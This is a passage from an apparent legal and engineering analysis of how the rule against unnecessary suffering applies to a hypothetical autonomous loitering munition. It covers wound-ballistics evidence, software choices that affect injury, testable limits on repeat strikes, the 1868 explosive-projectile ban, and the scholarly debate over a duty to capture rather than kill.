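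The 1899 declaration against bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body" comes closer to specifying an effect, but it still describes what happens to the bullet. Coupland points out that a manufacturer can give a permitted bullet a higher velocity and produce the same large wounds. Parks objected that an expanding bullet is less likely to pass through its target and hit a bystander, so he thought lawyers should judge such bullets case by case. When states extended the war crime of using them in 2010, they required proof that the user intended or knew that the bullet would "uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect". A prosecutor therefore has to prove uselessness, as under the general rule against unnecessary suffering. Adams reports that Parks drew support from the 2010 wording.

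The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the most precise of the three. It forbids laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as visual acuity below 20/200, measured with both eyes, with no prospect of recovery. An engineer can calculate whether a beam would do that at a given range. But the protocol does not cover blindness that a range-finder or other lawful laser causes incidentally, so the designer's purpose still matters. Coupland rejected the argument that blinding a soldier is kinder than killing one, on the grounds that ordinary weapons do not kill everyone they hit, and most of the wounded survive with injuries that surgeons can treat.

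The United States has a numerical approach for weapons that are not supposed to kill, such as blunt projectiles and acoustic devices. DoD Instruction 3200.19 governs how the Pentagon studies the effects of these non-lethal weapons on people. Developers estimate the "risk of significant injury", roughly the probability that a weapon will kill, cause permanent injury or inflict harm that needs more than basic medical care. They can then compare the estimate with the level that the weapon's military sponsors will accept.

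This improves on the SIrUS figures because the probability covers everyone exposed to the weapon, not just those who reach a hospital, and because developers must estimate it before anyone uses the weapon outside testing. However, it is poorly suited to lethal weapons. Version B, which attacks armed people with a fragmentation charge, would fail any such limit because it works as intended. An engineer can still borrow the form of the requirement, which specifies an injury, a use, a maximum probability and a confidence level.

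Even for non-lethal weapons, the estimate depends heavily on the conditions of use. Coupland warned that the dose that disables one person may kill another, and that armies will use these devices alongside ordinary weapons. A soldier who is too dazed to take cover is easier to shoot, and a risk figure for the device alone would not include such deaths.

### Evidence before anyone is wounded

Developers can't wound people in trials, so they estimate injuries by firing bullets and fragments into blocks of gelatin or soap. Gelatin springs back after the projectile passes, so high-speed cameras record how wide the temporary cavity became. Soap keeps the cavity's shape, so a technician can measure it afterwards. The laboratory can use either material to calculate how much energy the projectile lost at each depth. Coupland thought laboratories could test for the large-wounds criterion in this way,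 and the Swiss government had already proposed such a test to other states.

A gelatin block is useful for comparing two fragments, but it is a poor predictor of how many people will die because it has no arteries, organs or nerves and can't get infected. A casualty model partly fills that gap. Engineers first detonate the charge inside a ring of panels and record the mass, speed and direction of the fragments. A computer then simulates the same fragments flying towards a digital human body, traces their paths through the tissue, and assigns injuries based on medical data. Thousands of runs, with the body at different distances and in different postures, give the expected shares of people killed, wounded and unhurt.

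In the simplest model, a charge throws N fragments evenly in all directions, and a person who presents an area A at distance r can expect N × A / (4πr²) hits. With 1,200 fragments and a body area of half a square metre, a person at 5 metres can expect about 1.9 hits. If the fragments fly independently, the chance that all of them miss is about 15 per cent. Real charges do not spread their fragments evenly. A hit may also land on a finger or on the heart, so most of the work in a serious model is calculating what happens after a hit.

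Such models are limited by their medical data. Armies have mostly wanted to know whether a wounded soldier can go on fighting, and how soon he will stop. A model built for that purpose may contain very little about who will still be disabled ten years later, which a reviewer concerned with suffering needs to know.

Psychological harm is even harder to measure. All weapons cause fear and stress, and Coupland treats those reactions as neither specific nor abnormal, so the 1997 criteria applied only to weapons designed to act on the mind, for example by causing confusion or psychosis. The SIrUS records provide no baseline for subtler effects because they come from surgical wards, and gelatin tests cannot measure psychological effects at all. Symptoms may appear months later, in people who have also been bombed, bereaved and displaced, and no one can say with confidence which weapon caused the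 symptoms. Some of the people affected may never have been hit. For example, an aircraft that circles for half an hour and attacks whoever matches its target profile will frighten everybody who hears it. A developer can record how loud the aircraft is and how long it stays, but has no accepted way to convert those figures into an amount of suffering.

### A case with 200 patients

Suppose one state has already used version B, set to detonate 5 metres from its target, and a second state wants to buy it. As McClelland notes, a weapon in service elsewhere still counts as new for the buyer, so the buyer has to review it. Unusually, its reviewers have hospital data. Surgeons have graded 200 of the wounded and found grade 3 wounds in 34 (17 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 12 to 23 per cent).

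At the ICRC's rate for fragments, the reviewers would have expected about 17 such patients, half as many. The whole interval lies above 10 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The weapon would probably have failed the 1997 criteria at this point, whereas under the three questions of 1999 its sponsors now have to justify it.

The reviewers should first check whether these patients are comparable with those in the baseline. Perhaps ambulances reached these patients within minutes, and 18 of the 34 would have died on the way to a typical ICRC hospital. Without those 18, the figure would be 16 out of 182, or 8.8 per cent, which is close to the baseline. Faster transport would then explain the difference, and the weapon would be no worse than other fragmentation weapons in this respect.

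If transport doesn't explain the excess, the design may. Suppose the maker added a few heavy fragments to the charge so that version A could smash the sights and antennas of vehicles, and tests in gelatin show that these fragments cause the largest cavities. Version B carries the same charge, so they also hit the people it attacks. The reviewers ask for a model of version B with light fragments only. If it still puts 85 people in 100 out of action, the heavy fragments only enlarge the wounds version B causes, and the reviewers should refuse version B until the maker changes its charge. They could still accept the heavy fragments in version A.

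If the lighter charge stops only 60 people in 100, it falls below the minimum of 80 that the staff officers set in advance and no longer counts as an alternative. The reviewers then have to decide whether stopping 25 more people in every 100 justifies the additional grade 3 wounds, and the hospital data help them make a better-informed decision.

Version B's second problem is its field mortality, which the wound grades do not reveal. At 5 metres it kills 40 and wounds 45 of every 100 people attacked. If all the deaths occur before hospital, field mortality is 40 out of 85, or 47 per cent, more than twice the highest figure in the baseline. The warhead is ordinary and would not explain the difference. Version B's software brings the charge to within 5 metres every time, while the shells and grenades behind the ICRC's figures burst at varying distances from their victims, largely by chance.

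## Finding the machine's choices that affect injury

Many lawyers would say that the unnecessary-suffering rule applies only to the munition, which here means the charge and its fragments. They would exclude version B's software, even though it brings the charge to within 5 metres of someone every time. A reviewer who agrees can approve the charge and stop there, but one who disagrees has to find out what the software decides and which of those decisions affect people's injuries.

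### Munition or software

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) argues for looking only at the munition. Schmitt and Thurnher, both at the US Naval War College, were answering a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They thought the report confused the law on weapons that are unlawful in themselves, which includes the unnecessary-suffering rule, with the law on how people use weapons. They argued that Article 35(2) addresses only the weapon's effect on the person it hits, "not the manner of engagement". An autonomous aircraft could still break the rule by carrying an unlawful munition, such as a bomb whose fragments surgeons cannot easily find. The aircraft and bomb together would then be unlawful, but that would not justify banning autonomous aircraft that carry other munitions.

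Later writers reason in a similar way. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the rule of distinction mainly regulates how weapons are used, so the technology is rarely the problem. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that the standard definition of these weapons does not specify whether they are lethal or whether they attack people or objects. A surgeon therefore cannot predict what wounds a weapon will cause from the fact that it is autonomous.

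This argument is a convincing reply to a blanket ban based on suffering. If two identical charges go off at the same distance from the same person, the wounds will be the same whether a soldier or a program triggered them. But Schmitt and Thurnher put the word "autonomous" in brackets after "engagement", which suggests that they were discussing autonomy in general. They did not show that every decision the software makes is irrelevant. By their own standard, the effect on the person, version B's detonation distance matters, because reducing it from 5 metres to 1 metre raises deaths from 40 to 90 in every 100 people attacked.

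They also accept that Article 35(2), which covers methods as well as weapons, reflects customary law binding even the United States. This makes it possible to argue that software carries out a method.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) goes further and argues that a weapons review must consider a weapon's effects, foreseeable use and operational context as well as its physical composition. On that basis, an AI system that recognises targets is a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile, a drone or a data centre. The paper supports reviewing the software, but it is mainly about export controls and does not examine what the ban on unnecessary suffering requires of that software.

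The sensible conclusion is that autonomy matters to the ban on unnecessary suffering only when a software decision changes the injury. Engineers can find those decisions by experiment.

### Listing the choices

Engineers can find the software choices that affect injury by keeping the munition the same, changing one choice at a time, and checking whether the expected injuries change. Let *m* be the munition, *c* the full set of software choices, and P(injury | *m*, *c*) the expected shares of people killed, wounded and unhurt. A choice belongs on the list if two values that the software could use give different shares for the same *m*. Engineers should also vary choices in pairs, since some matter only in combination. For example, a fuze delay might make little difference unless the aircraft also touches the person.

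Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that the people who configure and launch an autonomous weapon may not know its exact target, or when, where and in what circumstances it will use force. The engineers therefore have to repeat this comparison across the range of conditions in which forces might use the weapon, not just for one typical attack.

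For the loitering aircraft, five choices are likely to matter.

The first choice is which effect to use. Each version carries a single charge, so this choice is limited, although the charge might have several settings. A system that carried both an explosive and a less lethal device would choose between them in every attack.

The next choice is where to detonate, which includes the distance from the target and the part of it the aircraft approaches. The ICRC's injury baseline assumes weapons that are not designed to strike a particular part of the body. If version B's software learned to approach people's faces, the baseline would no longer be a fair comparison, even though the explosive charge would be the same.

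The timing of an attack also affects the injuries it causes. Version A attacks armoured vehicles, so its reviewers would have considered injuries to a crew behind armour. If the crew climbs out just before the charge goes off, the fragments hit them unprotected and injure them much as version B would.

The last two choices are how many aircraft attack one person at the same time and whether another aircraft attacks afterwards. A later attack can change the results greatly. At 5 metres, 60 of every 100 people survive the first strike, and 45 of those survivors are out of action. If a second aircraft then attacks each survivor because it can't tell who is out of action, and the odds stay the same, 24 more people die, including 18 who were already out of action. Killing those 18 serves no military purpose, and it may also be an unlawful attack on people who are *hors de combat*.

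If aircraft keep attacking survivors in this way, the share killed after *n* strikes is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 64 per cent after two strikes, 78 after three and 92 after five. A reviewer who takes "inevitable" death to mean a death rate of at least 90 per cent would approve one strike but reject a policy of five, though every strike uses the same charge at the same distance.

### Weapon, method or single attack

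Whether a choice counts as part of the weapon or as a method of warfare depends largely on who makes it. A choice that the manufacturer fixes for every attack, such as a detonation distance written into the code, is best treated as part of the weapon. A choice that the armed forces adopt as a standard way of using the weapon, such as sending aircraft in pairs, looks like a method of warfare. A choice that an operator makes for a single attack falls mainly under the rules on attacks.

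Reviewers could reasonably disagree with this proposal, since states have never given an example of a forbidden method. For a party to Additional Protocol I, the label makes little practical difference because both the unnecessary-suffering rule and the duty to review cover methods. It matters more in a state whose lawyers review only weapons. There, a developer should include every listed choice in the weapon's technical description, so that lawyers don't leave one out of the review because someone called it a tactic.

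The table gives requirements for the five choices. The figures are invented, and each failure rate would need a stated confidence level, such as 95 per cent.

| Choice | Falls under | Requirement | Measure and threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Weapon | The aircraft uses only the charge setting that reviewers approved | Another setting in at most 1 in 10,000 runs | Simulations and configuration logs |
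| Place | Weapon | Version B never detonates closer than 4.5 metres to a person and never aims at a part of the body | Too close in at most 1 in 1,000 runs; no pattern of approach to any body part | Trials with dummies; inspection of the code |
| Time | Weapon if fixed in code, method if forces set it | Version A cancels its attack if its sensors show people leaving the vehicle | At most 1 missed cancellation in 100 staged exits | Trials with an inert charge |
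| Number at once | Method | No more than one aircraft attacks a person at a time | Two or more in at most 1 in 1,000 runs | Simulations with several aircraft |
| Repeat strike | Method | No second strike without fresh human approval | Unapproved strikes in at most 1 in 1,000 opportunities | Logs; trials with the radio link jammed |

The thresholds differ because software can check its own settings almost perfectly, but its ability to notice people climbing out of a vehicle depends on sensors, smoke and light. If the best achievable rate for missed cancellations is 1 in 10, the reviewers should know that before they approve version A for use near crews likely to abandon their vehicles.

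### A cap on repeat strikes

"No second strike without fresh human approval" still leaves a tester with questions. Each aircraft carries one charge, so the second strike always comes from a different aircraft, which may not know about the first. The aircraft also can't reliably tell whether it has found the same person. A testable version has to use place and time instead:

*After a detonation, no aircraft shall attack within 25 metres of that point for 10 minutes unless an operator approves the strike. The operator must give the approval after the detonation, on the basis of an image less than 30 seconds old. Without a valid approval, the aircraft shall not attack.*

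These limits sometimes protect too much and sometimes too little. An unhurt fighter 20 metres away gets 10 minutes of protection that the law does not require, and a wounded person gets none if his friends carry him 30 metres. Like the cap on expected deaths, these numbers are a policy choice.

The rule also works only if every aircraft receives a report of every detonation. If an enemy jams the link between them, an aircraft might attack a person whom another aircraft has just wounded. One solution, which works even if every radio fails, is to give each aircraft its own area, at least 25 metres from the next. A second strike in the same place then can't happen until an operator launches another aircraft into that area, and the operator can look at a new image first.

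Schmitt and Thurnher give two reasons why armed forces may resist such limits. Enemies can jam the link to a human operator, and future fighting may be too fast for people to keep up. Both objections are fair, and the cap does carry a risk, since 15 of every 100 people in the example can still shoot after the first strike. But the cap leaves the first strike autonomous and restricts only the second, when the chance of attacking someone who can no longer fight is highest. The necessary controls would not be unusual either. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, already called for "traceable feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

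Operators may approve second strikes out of habit. The trials should therefore include images of people who are plainly out of the fight, and record how often operators refuse. If they approve nearly all of those strikes, the approval requirement protects almost no one, even though the logs will show full compliance.

### Small explosive charges and the 400-gram limit

Version B also raises an older question because it uses a small explosive charge against one person. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 renounced the use in war of explosive projectiles weighing under 400 grammes, which is a very clear threshold for an engineer. According to its text, the declaration "fixed the technical limits at which the necessities of war ought to yield".

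The 400-gram figure came from the artillery of the time. It was the weight of the smallest artillery shell, according to *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)*, a chapter of the ICRC's customary law study (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012). *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) explains that the delegates wanted to separate shells from bullets because they saw the exploding rifle bullet as a "single enemy" munition. An ordinary bullet could already disable that enemy, so the explosion only made the wound worse.

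Suppose version B weighs 2 kilograms and its charge weighs 300 grams. The Declaration's limit applies to the weight of the projectile. If the charge stays on board until it explodes, the most natural reading is that the whole aircraft is the projectile, so the ban does not apply. If the aircraft drops the charge, the projectile weighs 300 grams and the ban applies. The injuries could be identical in both cases, and a maker could avoid the ban by adding 100 grams of ballast to the charge. Read literally, the limit is easy to test but does almost nothing to protect people from this kind of weapon. The Declaration also binds only its parties, in wars among themselves, and only nineteen states adhered to it in 1868 and 1869.

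Later practice has narrowed the ban considerably. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck report that other states did not object when armies introduced exploding anti-aircraft bullets in the First World War, or when they later introduced lighter grenades and exploding bullets for use against equipment. Trobec adds the example of 40-millimetre grenades, which soldiers have fired from launchers since the Vietnam War.

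In the 1920s, a commission of jurists excused explosive bullets in air combat because a pilot could not switch ammunition according to the target (Ruys 2012, *The XM25 Individual Airburst Weapon System*). Software in an autonomous weapon may be able to make that switch. If an aircraft had one setting for vehicles and another for people, its maker could not use the same excuse when the aircraft used the wrong one.

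Ruys was writing about the XM25, which closely resembles version B. This shoulder-fired American weapon used 25-millimetre rounds that could burst in the air at a programmed distance, which a chip measured by counting the round's rotations. Ruys assumed that the rounds weighed less than 400 grams, since similar ones weighed 132 grams. In his view, the ban survives in customary law only as a prohibition on explosive infantry munitions for use against a single enemy. Trobec reports that Ruys treats explosives that do not depend on impact, such as grenades, differently because armies have used them widely against people without protest.

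*The XM25 Individual Semi-automatic Airburst Weapon System* (2013), an article in an Australian law journal, reached the opposite conclusion. It called the XM25 illegal because of the projectile's weight, the foreseeable risk that some rounds would explode inside people, and the superfluous injury that would probably follow.

Version B is hard to classify in this debate because its charge resembles a grenade, which armies are allowed to use, but its software directs that charge at one selected person, much as a rifle directs a bullet. A lawyer could treat it as an accepted weapon by considering only the munition, or as an explosive used against a single enemy by considering the whole system. The first view is probably closer to current law, since soldiers have long thrown grenades at individual enemies. But states have tolerated this when people aimed the grenades by hand, often badly, and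 they might not tolerate a machine that does it accurately thousands of times.

### Explosions inside the body

The customary rule is narrower than the 1868 ban but has no weight limit. In the ICRC's wording, it prohibits "the anti-personnel use of bullets which explode within the human body". Version B is not a bullet in the ordinary sense, and its charge explodes outside the body at either 5 metres or 1 metre. The rule would matter more for a very small aircraft that flew into a person and then detonated.

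Trobec gives a reason to treat such a weapon as worse than a grenade. An exploding bullet carries two "packages of energy", wounding first through its speed on impact and again when its charge explodes. Trobec thinks the 1868 ban is fundamentally about combining the two, since each makes the other unnecessary. The argument applies better to a rifle bullet than to a slow drone, whose impact may add little to the injury from the explosion.

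Lawyers disagree about what makes a bullet unlawful under the customary rule. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law whom Trobec finds convincing, looks at the purpose of the design. Henckaerts (2007), in *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, explains that the ICRC's study avoided the word "designed" because it would require proof of what the designer intended. If a projectile foreseeably explodes in the body in normal use, he argues, it does so as a result of its design, whatever the designer wanted. By the same reasoning, if an aircraft's software regularly causes it to detonate against people's bodies, its maker can't dismiss this as an accident of the code.

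The US Army seems to have accepted something close to this in at least one review. A book by Knut Dörmann, excerpted by the Case Matrix Network, describes how Army reviewers considered a bullet that would explode when it met resistance from equipment, body armour or bone. They concluded that the law prohibits using a bullet against people if it "will explode on impact with the human body".

Governments can dispute the tests even when they agree on the standard. The ICRC concluded from trials on blocks of soap that 12.7-millimetre multi-purpose rounds would often explode inside a person. Ruys recounts that critics objected that the 100-metre range did not match the round's intended use and that the test material was denser than human tissue. In reply to American criticism, Henckaerts pointed out that a Swiss test range had run the trials under internationally accepted protocols. In 2006 the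 ICRC acknowledged that some states had sponsored their own tests and reached different conclusions.

A developer can avoid most of this dispute with a stricter requirement that version B shall never detonate while touching a person or inside a person's body. The minimum distance of 4.5 metres already implies this, but a separate requirement is useful because a fuze can fail even when navigation works. The trials should include collisions with dummies in clothing, equipment and body armour, at the speeds and angles expected in use. The developer should agree on the test material with the reviewers beforehand. The question is easier for version A because the British manual allows explosive ammunition for defeating equipment, even though it may incidentally wound people.

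### Missed choices and quiet updates

The easiest mistake at this step is to review only the warhead. A ministry may already have approved the charge for version A, or for use as a hand grenade, and treat that approval as covering version B. Older law encourages this mistake. *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (Coupland and Loye, 2003) describes the ban on these bullets as based on technical specifications for their construction. Reviewers used to such rules may ask for drawings of the charge without asking how close to people it will go off. The approval should therefore name the software version and the permitted value of each choice on the list, so that nobody unknowingly applies the approval to a different aircraft.

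Software updates that affect injury are harder to catch because their developers may be working on something else. Suppose an update to version B's navigation shifts the average detonation distance from 5 metres to 4. In the simple fragment model, the expected number of hits rises from 1.9 to 3.0, and the chance that every fragment misses falls from about 15 per cent to 5 per cent. The test reports on the charge remain accurate, and the update notes cover only navigation.

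Before releasing any update, the developer can run the same simulated attacks on the old and new software and compare the injuries. With 10,000 independent runs on each version and a death rate near 40 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the developer could usually distinguish a change of 2 points or more from chance. An update with such a change would go back for a weapons review. The developer should always compare the update with the version that the reviewers approved. If engineers compare each update only with the one before it, ten updates that each add 1 point could raise the death rate from 40 to 50 per cent without triggering a review.

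## Deciding whether the machine must wound or capture instead of kill

The limits so far govern how version B attacks a person. They assume that it may attack him even when a lighter wound or a capture would also take him out of the fighting. Armies generally assume the same about their soldiers. Blum (2010) explains in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* that the law lets soldiers kill an enemy who is asleep in barracks, swimming in a lake or retreating, without warning him or offering him the chance to surrender.

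One common defence of the permission to kill is that a soldier who tries to arrest an armed enemy may die in the attempt. Version B has no life to lose, but that matters only if the permission rests on the risk to the attacker.

### Status or threat

On the usual reading, the authority to kill an enemy fighter rests on his status. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, by Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), maintains that armed forces may use lethal force as a first resort against an identified enemy fighter, and that this authority ends only when he is *hors de combat*. The attacker's safety may be a good reason for the rule, but the rule applies even when the attacker is safe. A drone pilot on another continent has the same authority as an infantryman under fire, and so would the operator who launches version B.

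Blum wants to change the rule to protect soldiers who pose no real threat, such as a cook or a pilot on leave, from direct attack. Forces would have to capture or disable other soldiers rather than kill them wherever feasible. Blum argues that killing ordinary soldiers contributes less to victory than it once did, and that the sensors advanced armies use to distinguish fighters from civilians could also distinguish dangerous fighters from harmless ones. But Blum concedes that neither customary law nor any military manual includes a duty to use the least harmful means.

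Blum notes that unmanned weapons make the threat test harder to apply because it becomes unclear who is under threat. A rifleman shooting at version B endangers only a machine, but an hour later he may be shooting at a patrol.

### The ICRC's guidance and its critics

In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Section IX of the guidance also said that armies may use only as much force against anyone they may lawfully attack as is "actually necessary" for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. It quoted Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the ICRC, who had written that soldiers should capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him, if the result is the same.

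The guidance did not impose a duty to capture in all circumstances. It did not call for forces to accept extra risk to themselves or to civilians, and it treated the limit as most relevant where the attacker controls the area.

Even so, many military lawyers objected. Some of the outside experts complained that the ICRC had introduced the analysis late in the consultations. *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2010) recounts that Schmitt and others withdrew their names from the guidance over disagreements that varied by expert, and that the ICRC then published it without naming any participants. Parks, the Pentagon lawyer, called Section IX "legally incorrect" in the title of his critique.

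The critics' main legal arguments are that Additional Protocol I requires attackers who have a choice of similar objectives to pick the one that endangers civilians least, but has no matching provision for fighters, and that when armies do hold their fire, they do so as a matter of policy rather than law. Schmitt also objected to the word "actually", because a rule containing it would condemn a soldier who reasonably but wrongly believed that force was necessary. An engineer can avoid this problem by judging each of the aircraft's decisions against the sensor data it had at the time.

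### Goodman's case for a duty to use less force

Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, finds a firmer basis for requiring capture in the unnecessary-suffering rule itself. He argues that if killing gains nothing over capture, the death is superfluous injury. In one of his examples, special forces find an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoot him in the head, when they could easily arrest him. In another, soldiers drop grenades on a fighter trapped at the bottom of a well, though they have time to wait for him to give up.

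Goodman's evidence comes mostly from the years before states adopted the Protocol in 1977. In 1973 a group of mainly government experts set out the same order of preference as Pictet: capture, light injury, grave injury, then death. In 1974 the Swedish delegate Hans Blix took a similar position at the diplomatic conference, and Switzerland agreed with him. Goodman admits that the Protocol does not state the duty expressly. He also defines the duty narrowly. It covers only killing that is "manifestly unnecessary", it can exempt attackers from taking any risk themselves, and a breach need not be a war crime.

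Ohlin (2013), in *The Capture-Kill Debate*, disputes this history and denies that the drafters adopted a least-harm test. In *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (Opinio Juris, 2013), Kevin Heller objects to the use of Article 35(2). He points to the ICRC's draft of the article, which forbade means and methods that uselessly aggravate the suffering of "disabled adversaries" or make their death inevitable. In his view, the article restricts what a weapon or method does to the people it disables, and does not forbid killing someone the attacker could have captured. Goodman replied on Lawfare that his critics would let armies kill even when killing clearly brings no military benefit.

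In *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), Schmitt also denies any duty to wound or capture, and adds that soldiers rarely get the chance to wound rather than kill. But he would treat a fighter who has been "effectively captured" as already *hors de combat*. That would probably protect both the commander in the shower and the man in the well, so the two scholars would often reach the same result. They still disagree about fighters who are free to move and shoot, as most of version B's targets would be.

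Goodman's drafting history is impressive, but it mostly shows that influential people favoured the principle, and the states that adopted the Protocol left it out of the text. For autonomous weapons, his best evidence concerns who should apply the principle. Frits Kalshoven, a Dutch lawyer who reported on the 1974 weapons conference in Lucerne, wrote an essay mocking the idea of a soldier choosing among weapons as a golfer chooses among clubs. Critics of the ICRC often cite it, but Goodman points out that Kalshoven gave Pictet's argument "full weight" when it was addressed to the authorities who arm the forces and to commanders who have a choice of weapons. The people who decide what version B carries are in that position, and they have months to choose and are not under fire.

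### What changes when the attacker has no life to lose

If the permission to kill depends on a person's status, replacing the soldier with a machine makes no legal difference. If Goodman or the ICRC is right, it matters a good deal, because the main reason they accept for not using less force is risk to the attacker's personnel, and losing an uncrewed aircraft does not endanger them. The Israeli Supreme Court went further in its 2006 judgment on targeted killing, requiring the army to consider arresting a suspect even at some risk to soldiers, unless the risk was too great.

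But the risk to other people remains. Suppose version B detects a fighter 300 metres from a friendly patrol. If it only wounds him and he keeps his rifle, he can still shoot at the patrol. Version B can't hold a prisoner either, so soldiers would have to approach the man, search him and take him away, which brings back the danger that sending a machine had removed. Capture is therefore realistic only when troops are nearby and can reach him safely. Otherwise the aircraft's only options are a more deadly attack, a less deadly attack or waiting.

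### The argument from the machine's own advantages

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood uses the usual case for autonomous weapons to argue against those that kill. He grants supporters' claims that machines aim better than people, process information faster, and can go closer to a target because losing a machine matters far less than losing a life. He notes that anyone who denies these claims gives up a main argument for the weapons. That is fair to supporters who promise cleaner wars, but Wood's argument has less force against an army that wants version B simply because it is cheap or keeps working when the enemy jams its radio.

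Goodman next argues that armies need to inflict casualties, not deaths. In American military usage, a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, whatever the reason. The 1973 experts, one of Goodman's sources, noted that the states that banned expanding bullets evidently did not accept keeping soldiers out of the fighting for longer as a justification for worse wounds. This answers the possible objection that wounded soldiers, unlike dead ones, can recover and return.

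The next premise is that such an accurate machine could disable people without trying to kill them, by aiming at the limbs or lower torso. Wood suggests that "a bullet through the knee" would usually be enough. This is the weakest step in the argument, because leg wounds can be fatal when they cut an artery, and a fighter behind a wall may show only his head. A weapon that routinely shattered knees would also cause a characteristic permanent disability, one of the effects that the SIrUS group counted as superfluous injury. Most people would rather lose a knee than die, but the ban on blinding lasers shows that states do not always accept a maiming weapon just because its victims survive.

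Wood concludes from these premises that a lethal design would probably break the unnecessary-suffering rule. By his own account, however, the treaties forbid weapons that *ensure* death when disabling would work equally well. Version B, when set to 5 metres, leaves 60 of every 100 people alive, so it does not ensure death. To condemn that setting, Wood would need the broader principle that every avoidable death is superfluous, which Goodman's opponents deny.

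Restraint uses up aircraft and time even when it puts no soldier at risk. *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2010) quotes a definition of military necessity that includes saving "time, life, and money", so these losses matter. But the law already requires armies to use some resources for their enemies' sake, such as food for prisoners. Version B would need 15 follow-up aircraft to make the 5-metre setting as effective as the 1-metre one, and each would avoid about three deaths. Whether that justifies using them depends on what else the aircraft could do that day.

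A wounded fighter may still fire, set off explosives or direct artillery by radio, so wounding is not always as effective as killing. This objection is weaker when the comparison counts only wounded people who can no longer fight, as the column for "wounded and out of action" does, provided that the trials properly measure whether they can still fight.

No available device reliably disables an armed person at a distance without a serious risk of killing him. Stun guns reach roughly ten metres and work for seconds at a time. Blum asked why armies would still need lethal force if non-lethal weapons proved effective, and mentioned devices that would stun soldiers or put them to sleep. Sixteen years later, non-lethal weapons have still not proved effective for a small aircraft facing people with rifles.

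The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention rules out the obvious solution, sleeping gas, because it covers chemicals that temporarily incapacitate as well as those that kill. It also forbids using riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. The law therefore removes one of the few ways to make the harmless weapon that Wood's argument seems to need. Incapacitating gas can also be lethal. When Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, it killed more than a hundred hostages.

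Heller reads the rule as covering weapons, not single uses of them. This is a serious problem for Goodman, who wants to regulate individual killings, but less of a problem for Wood, who insists that an autonomous weapon is a weapon and not a soldier. A lawyer who accepts that fixed software is part of the weapon can't dismiss Wood's argument by saying that the rule ignores single uses.

Wood proposes that when only killing will work, the machine should ask a human for permission. But he also lets operators give blanket permission in advance, and an operator who launches version B over a chosen area has arguably already done so. He also concedes that if lethal machines fight better, the unnecessary-suffering rule does not forbid them, though states must demonstrate the advantage in a weapons review before using them. His argument still supports a useful requirement for evidence. Before approving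 a deadly setting, reviewers should see a trial that compares it with a less deadly one.

### Three candidate requirements

Suppose engineers add a third setting to version B, at 2 metres. At this setting, the weapon kills 75 of every 100 people it attacks and puts another 22 out of action. For each setting *a*, let *D(a)* be the number killed and *S(a)* the number stopped, whether dead or wounded. The three views permit different settings.

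| Requirement | Permitted setting | Result for version B | Killed per 100 | Stopped per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 1 metre allowed | 90 | 98 |
| Less harm at negligible cost | Lowest *D(a)* among settings with *S(a)* within 2 of the best | 2 metres | 75 | 97 |
| Least harmful effective option | Lowest *D(a)* among settings with *S(a)* of at least 80 | 5 metres | 40 | 85 |

If Corn and colleagues or Schmitt are right, engineers don't have to design the aircraft to wound or capture instead of kill. It must still spare anyone who is *hors de combat*, which for Schmitt includes anyone effectively captured.

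**Less harm at negligible cost** is closest to Goodman and the ICRC. In words, the requirement might read:

*The aircraft shall use the option with the fewest expected deaths, provided that it stops at most 2 fewer people in 100 than the most effective option, delays the attack by no more than 30 seconds, and adds no measurable risk to friendly troops or civilians.*

The choice of setting depends heavily on the tolerance of 2. If the tolerance were 13, the same requirement would lead to the 5-metre setting, which would save another 35 lives per 100 attacks. The staff officers should set both the tolerance and the minimum of 80 before the trials.

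This view also covers cases where waiting is best. If troops report that they can safely detain a trapped fighter, and he can't hurt anyone meanwhile, the aircraft should hold its fire and send them his position. The 30-second limit would then need an exception. Goodman describes two burdens of proof, and in software each becomes a default. Either the aircraft attacks unless its data clearly show that waiting is safe, or it waits unless its data show that an attack is needed. With poor data, the first default kills enemies who posed no danger, and the second may get friendly troops killed.

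Blum proposes requiring **the least harmful effective option**. A maker who applied the alternatives test cautiously would already have followed this rule for the detonation distance, but here it covers everything the aircraft could do, including not attacking. It also affects the choice of payload. Imagine an aircraft with a small gun whose first shot kills 10 people in 100 and puts 65 out of action, stopping 75 when 80 are required. If an operator approves a second shot at each of the 25 still fighting, and the odds stay the same, the totals become about 94 stopped, including 12 or 13 killed. On these invented figures, the gun stops more people than version B's charge does at 5 metres and kills far fewer. The charge stops slightly more people than the gun at 1 or 2 metres, but only 80 are required, so version B fails the rule at every distance. Wood would go further and forbid version B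 to use its charge without human permission, since even its mildest setting kills 40 in 100.

Having no requirement is probably closest to how most armed forces read the law today. The middle requirement is still worth building, because by design it gives up very little and would satisfy a reviewer who sides with Goodman. The minimum detonation distance of 4.5 metres, adopted earlier for version B, is stricter than either view demands. A state that holds either view can keep that minimum but would have to defend it as policy.

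## Making the machine stop when a person can no longer fight

Goodman and Schmitt disagree about fighters who can still shoot, but neither would allow an attack on someone who is already *hors de combat*. The duty not to attack such a person is much clearer than a duty to capture. It is still hard to build into version B, because the aircraft must detect that a person has surrendered, become a prisoner or collapsed.

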